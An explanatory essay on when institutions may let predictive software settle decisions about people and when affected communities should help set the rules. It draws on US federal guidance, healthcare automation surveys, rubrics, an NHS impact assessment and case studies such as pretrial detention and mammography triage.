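In the United States, the main federal guidance is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. It covers AI that federal agencies use as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Its minimum practices include consulting end users and the public and using their feedback. The 2024 guidance it replaced named "affected communities" instead of end users. The change matters because the end user of a benefits tool may be a caseworker rather than an applicant. A senior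 official can waive a minimum practice by giving written reasons, and the memorandum doesn't bind state courts or private hospitals.

An agency could comply with Article 27 or the US memorandum and still use a tool that every affected group told it to abandon. Idaho's recipients have a stronger position because they can ask a judge to enforce the settlement, but they can't vote down the new formula either.

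### How to test whether participation works

A fair test would compare similar tools designed with and without participation. Suppose twelve counties each plan to buy a tool that predicts missed hearings. A researcher could randomly choose six to hold a paid panel of former defendants and give the other six the same amount to hire an outside auditor. Without the auditors, the panels might look useful only because the design had been reviewed a second time. Twelve counties would be enough to detect only large effects.

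| Measure | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed | The target, data, threshold and appeal process before and after the panel meets | Developers may add a bad feature so that they can agree to remove it |
| Errors found | Faults the panel reports that a later check confirms | A good first design leaves fewer to find |
| Appeals | How many people appeal and how many succeed | A clearer letter may lead to more appeals |
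| Acceptance | Whether people who received bad news think the procedure was fair | People may accept a bad tool because someone consulted them |
| Cost | Fees, staff time, delay and participants' unpaid time | A panel's benefits may arrive years after the bill |

For the first measure, the developers would have to write down their planned design before the panel met. The researcher could then see what changed and ask why. A panel may approve a design unchanged because it was already good, but if all six panels changed nothing, the counties should ask whether the panels had any influence.

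Panels may be especially good at finding errors that come from how officials keep records. For example, a former defendant might point out that the county marks a hearing as missed even when the person was in another county's jail that day. A developer with only the court files could easily train the tool on those entries without noticing the error.

The success rate of appeals can fall even when more mistakes are being corrected. Suppose that before the panel met, 20 of every 1,000 people whom the tool rated high risk appealed, and 10 succeeded. The panel rewrites the letter that explains how to appeal, and now 60 appeal and 24 succeed. The success rate has fallen from 50% to 40%, but 14 more people per 1,000 have had a mistake corrected. To learn whether the tool itself had improved, the county would also have to check a random sample of the people who didn't appeal.

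Researchers should measure acceptance among people who received an unfavourable decision, because panel members may like a process simply because they were part of it. Acceptance should also count for less if the tool makes more mistakes than before.

The last comparison is between the cost of a panel and the cost of getting the same result another way. If a panel costs $30,000 and its discovery about the jail records spares 100 people a wrongly high score in the first year, the county has paid $300 per person. If an auditor could find the same error for $10,000, the county would need another reason to pay for the panel, such as its members' views on how many needless detentions are acceptable to prevent one missed hearing.

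## What criteria draw the boundary?

Before an institution adopts a predictive tool, it can use a published checklist or procedure to help it decide. Four are detailed enough to compare: a matrix based on surveys, a rubric, a guidebook of questions and an impact assessment. They differ mainly in who answers the questions and whether anybody can stop the project.

### What healthcare workers would automate

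In *Towards better healthcare*, Frühwirt and Duckworth (2019) asked 150 healthcare practitioners to rate the routine activities of their own professions from 1 to 4, first on how far existing technology could automate each activity and then on how desirable complete automation would be. An earlier study had asked 156 experts in fields such as machine learning and robotics a question similar to the first.

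The researchers described each activity by the skills, knowledge and abilities that the relevant occupations require. They trained a statistical model on each set of ratings and used the models to score 191 activities. The technical experts were more optimistic about what technology could do, with an average score of 2.54 compared with the practitioners' 2.26. Practitioners were fairly open to automation, with an average desirability of 2.83 on a scale where 2 means undesirable and 3 means desirable.

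The matrix combines the technical experts' view of what is possible with the practitioners' view of what is desirable. Maintaining medical equipment scores high on both, and counselling people about their mental health scores low on both. Practitioners wanted software to develop treatment plans, but the technical experts thought it couldn't yet do so. Surgery is in the remaining quadrant, possible but unwanted.

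Some of these placements could easily change. Practitioners gave surgery a score of 2.10 for how far technology could automate it, close to "mostly not automatable", so surgery would change quadrant if the matrix used their scores. "Develop treatment plans for patients or clients" scored 1.72 for feasibility and 3.58 for desirability, while the almost identical "develop medical treatment plans" scored 2.71 and 2.77. This is probably because different occupations perform the two activities, so the scores partly reflect the occupations.

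The activities are also too broad to settle a real dispute. One activity, analysing test data or images to inform diagnosis, covers both choosing which mammograms need a second reader and clearing a woman without any human reading her mammogram. Frühwirt and Duckworth treat practitioners as the people affected, though they accept that patients might have different preferences. They offer the matrix to policymakers but don't report anyone using it to make a decision.

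### Questions for developers and public agencies

Wang and colleagues turned their seven critiques of predictive optimization into a rubric of 27 questions. *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, an article by two of them, explains that campaigners can use the rubric to challenge a tool and developers to check their own. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) had proposed related questions about whether a prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it.

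The rubric doesn't cover software that reads scans. None of the critiques it is based on addresses what people would get if the institution rejected the tool, so a legal-aid office could find every flaw in its intake software and still not know whether to stop using it.

There is some evidence that published criticism can change decisions. Wang and colleagues report that Oregon withdrew a tool for choosing which families social workers should investigate, after critics wrote about racial bias in Allegheny County's similar tool. That happened in 2022, before the rubric was published, so the rubric couldn't have influenced the decision.

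*The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) is for public agencies that have not yet decided to build or buy anything. It gives a case from Michigan to show why timing matters. The state's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system for over two years before it realised that more than 90% of the system's accusations were false. By then the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

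The researchers developed the guidebook with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers, and eleven advocates from community groups. Each participant first suggested questions without seeing anyone else's, then commented on the collected list. This process produced 132 questions about the tool's goals, its social and legal effects, its data and models, and the agency's ability to manage it. For one question, staff imagine that the tool works perfectly and say what problems this would create elsewhere. For example, if the court tool predicted missed hearings perfectly, the jail might fill up.

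Kawakami and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because they didn't want the guidebook to become a compliance exercise. This encourages discussion but sets no standard that a tool must meet, so an agency could discuss all 132 questions honestly and still approve a bad tool. The advocates helped write the questions, but the current version is for agency staff to discuss among themselves, and the researchers left a version for community members to future work. The four participating agencies planned to try the guidebook, but the paper came before those trials, so it has no evidence that the guidebook changed a decision.

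### An impact assessment for NHS data

Developers who need data have a reason to answer difficult questions if whoever controls the data can refuse them access. *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), by the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes a process designed for a proposed national collection of medical images from England's National Health Service (NHS). Companies and researchers would have to complete the assessment before they could use the images to train or test a model.

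It has seven steps:

1. The developers spend three to five hours describing the best and worst results their system could have, who might suffer harm, and how to prevent it.
2. A data access committee rejects incomplete or careless applications.
3. Eight to twelve patients and members of the public, from a paid panel of 25–30, question the developers at a workshop. An NHS note-taker writes an account, which the panel members check.
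4. The developers revise their assessment.
5. The committee compares the revision with the account of the workshop, then grants or refuses access.
6. The NHS publishes the completed assessment.
7. The developers update it as the system changes.

Comparing the two documents makes it harder for developers to play down what the panel told them. If the accounts differ a lot, the committee can demand more work or refuse access. The committee must also consider whether a patient affected by the system would find the plans for preventing harm reasonable.

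But the panel itself can't refuse anything. The committee has at least eleven members, only two of whom represent patients, and the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that those two may have little power. It also acknowledges that the committee sits inside the NHS, could face political pressure, and has no legal basis to protect it from budget cuts. The Institute would have liked a second workshop where participants could judge whether the NHS should deploy the finished system. As designed, the process controls access to data but doesn't determine how much a hospital should automate.

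The NHS began testing the process on existing image collections in spring 2022, according to slides from the polling company Ipsos (2022). NHS England's *Governing the use of data for AI*, last edited in February 2026, describes the trial as still under way but labels the whole programme as completed. The University of Edinburgh's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* summarises a 2024 review of the £170 million programme that commissioned the assessment, but doesn't mention the assessment. Nobody seems to have published results showing whether the committee refused any projects or whether developers changed any.

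### Two lists of criteria

The lists below synthesize the evidence and arguments in the earlier sections, and none of the four instruments contains them in this form. An institution should apply them to each decision separately, because software that can safely approve a request may not be able to refuse one safely.

An institution has a good case for letting software settle a case if:

- **The software has a verified advantage on real outcomes.** Researchers have tested it under the conditions in which the institution will use it, and have counted what happened to people, such as missed cancers. Agreement with doctors is weaker evidence.
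- **The target is observable.** The institution will eventually find out whether a decision was right, including for the people it refused or detained.
- **Someone can find and reverse the errors.** This requires checks on a random sample of the cases that no person sees. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that the parents had no way to challenge.
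- **People have a working route to a person.** That person needs the time, information and authority to change the result. If hardly anyone uses the route, the institution should find out why.
- **The people affected have freely consented, or the law authorises the decision.** Legal authority makes automation permissible, but it doesn't make the software accurate.
- **The comparison is fair.** The software does better than the service people would otherwise get, including any realistic improvement to that service.

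The case for participation is strong if:

- **The choice involves contested values**, such as how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime.
- **The burdens fall on people with little power**, who can't easily go elsewhere or get an official's attention.
- **Affected people know something that nobody else does**, such as why a reminder never reached them.
- **The decision is still open to change**, so that what they say can make a difference.

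The last item is a condition rather than a reason. If the first three hold but the county has already signed a five-year contract for its court tool, the county should try to reopen the contract. It shouldn't hold a panel that can change only the colour of the warning light, or conclude that defendants have no claim to be heard.

### Six cases

"Disputed" marks a verdict on which people who know the facts can reasonably disagree.

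| Case | May software settle it? | Should affected people help set the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography triage | Yes, for choosing between one reader and two. A trial counted missed cancers, and a radiologist still reads every image. | Yes, on how many needless recalls are worth one more cancer found. Patients can add less on how to build the model. |
| Prescription renewal | Disputed. Not yet without a doctor's prior review, because the published figures measure agreement with doctors and not patients' health. | Yes. Patients know why they run out of medicine, and the state can still change the list of drugs. |
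| Insurers' care predictions | No, for ending payment. A group's average stay can't show that one patient is ready to go home, and few patients appeal. | Yes. The patients are ill, and the insurer saves money if they leave early. |
| Legal-aid intake | Yes, for offering an interview. Disputed for refusals, because wrong ones stay hidden but the office may lack the staff to check them all. | Yes. Deciding which problems deserve scarce help is a value judgment, though grant conditions limit the choice. |
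| Documents-only arbitration | Disputed. Yes, if two businesses freely choose it for a small claim, though nobody has shown that the awards are better. | Little need while either side can decline. Yes, if companies put it in consumer contracts. |
| Pretrial detention | No, for jail. The court can't observe whether a jailed person would have appeared, and it can't give back the days. Disputed for release on a low score. | Yes, on the threshold. Disputed how much authority a panel should have, since victims also bear the errors. |

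The verdict on arbitration is more permissive than the one on prescriptions, although the evidence for arbitration is weaker. Two builders who choose software risk their own money and can compare the software with an ordinary arbitrator. A patient who renews a prescription also consents, but she may not know that her blood test is overdue, so she may not see the risk she is accepting. Someone who thinks a binding decision always needs a human author would still reject automated arbitration. The question is partly hypothetical for now, because a human arbitrator signs each award.

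Utah could narrow the dispute over prescriptions by randomly assigning patients to the software or to their usual doctor, then comparing missed doses, overdue blood tests and hospital admissions. If the software's patients did as well on all three, members of the licensing board who object on safety grounds would have less reason to insist on prior review. If they missed fewer doses but more blood tests, the two sides could still disagree about which matters more.

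The disagreement over pretrial release is partly about who bears the risk. Automatic release on a low score, as in Kentucky, is attractive because it spares a defendant the wait for a judge, and a court can observe whether he returns. But if he hurts someone, the victim never consented to the risk and nobody can undo the injury. Kentucky limits automatic release to nonviolent misdemeanours, which is one reasonable compromise.

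### Worse than a good doctor, better than none

Requiring a fair comparison causes problems when the alternative is no service at all, because software may be worse than a competent professional and still leave most people better off.

The figures for diabetic eye disease show how large the benefit can be. Suppose 100 patients at a clinic have the disease. If the clinic refers everyone for an ordinary eye exam and 22% go, as in the trial with young patients, doctors will find at most 22 cases. If everyone takes the software's test at the clinic, it will flag 87 of the 100, and if 64% of those see a specialist, about 56 will be seen. The gap is wide, although the rates come from different studies and age groups, so the comparison is only a rough illustration.

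By the same arithmetic, even an inaccurate tool can beat a poor service. At those rates of attendance, software that missed two thirds of cases would send about as many patients to a specialist as the old referrals did. A company could truthfully call that software no worse than current practice, but it would also harm some people. Even with the better software, about three of the 13 patients it wrongly reassures would otherwise have gone for an exam and learned that they were ill.

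People who accept the software on these terms argue that refusing it harms patients for a shortage they didn't cause. It is hard to tell a patient who is losing her sight that she can't have a useful test because a richer patient has a better one. Critics reply that the shortage can be fixed. If cheap software makes it less noticeable, a health service may never hire the missing doctors, leaving poorer patients with worse care permanently.

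The disagreement depends largely on whether the service would improve without the software. Suppose the clinic would otherwise hire an eye doctor in two years, which would raise attendance from 22% to 80%. Of the 100 patients with the disease each year, 56 would reach a specialist with the software, 22 with the present service and 80 with the improved service. Using the software for two years and then hiring the doctor is clearly best. If buying the software means that the clinic never hires anyone, then by waiting, the clinic would get 68 fewer patients to a specialist over the first two years but 24 more in each later year. It would take almost three more years to make up the difference. If the clinic waits and the promised doctor never arrives, 34 fewer patients would reach a specialist every year, with no later gain.

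An institution that justifies a tool as "better than nothing" should publish how the tool compares with both the present service and a good professional. It should also set a date to reconsider the tool, and use some of the money it saves to improve the human service. If it has a legal duty to provide that service, its failure to do so is a poor reason to replace the service permanently.

Some tools don't meet even the lower standard. For example, a tenant might skip her hearing because legal-aid software wrongly turned her away. An office that uses such a tool should measure how many people stop looking for help after being turned away.

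### A public that rejects a tool that would save lives

Suppose a good trial shows that letting the ward tool call the emergency team automatically would prevent ten deaths a year among a hospital's 10,000 patients. A panel of former patients hears the evidence, discusses it for three days and votes against the tool. The two lists now conflict, because the case for automation is strong but the hospital promised the panel real influence.

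The hospital needs to know why the panel objected. Some members may think the trial was wrong or that the hospital is hiding bad results. An independent check could address those doubts. Others may object to something the hospital can change, such as the vendor's right to keep their records. A third group may accept every figure and still dislike having software decide when a doctor comes to the bed. The hospital could instead let a nurse decide after seeing the score. If that version would prevent eight of the ten deaths a year that the original would, the remaining disagreement is about two deaths a year.

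Sometimes each patient can decide whether a tool is used in her own care. A woman can refuse to have software read her mammogram without preventing others from using it, so the panel's objection is a reason to offer a choice, not to withdraw the tool. Individual choice is harder to offer with the ward tool, because one emergency team serves everyone and an alarm for one patient delays its visit to another.

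The strongest reason to override the panel is that the people who would die cannot vote as a group. Suppose most of the ten preventable deaths would be among patients with sickle-cell disease, whose warning signs the nurses often miss, and only one panel member has the disease. The majority would then be refusing a benefit that would mainly go to others. The panel's vote deserves more weight if its members would bear the tool's burdens for somebody else's benefit, for example if the tool worked by constantly filming everyone on the ward.

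Overriding the panel can also lead to deaths. If distrust keeps 100 people away from the hospital, and ten of them die who would have survived with treatment, the tool's whole benefit is lost. The hospital shouldn't assume people will stay away, because an objection in a meeting may not change where they go when they are ill. It could try the tool on a few wards and see whether admissions fall.

If the panel still objects after the changes and the new evidence, the decision should probably go to a body that answers to the whole public, such as an elected council or a health minister. That body could reasonably choose to save the ten lives. If it does, it should publish a reply to each of the panel's objections, let patients opt out where possible, and set a date on which the hospital will switch the tool off if deaths haven't fallen. The hospital should also stop saying that its patients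 approved the tool.
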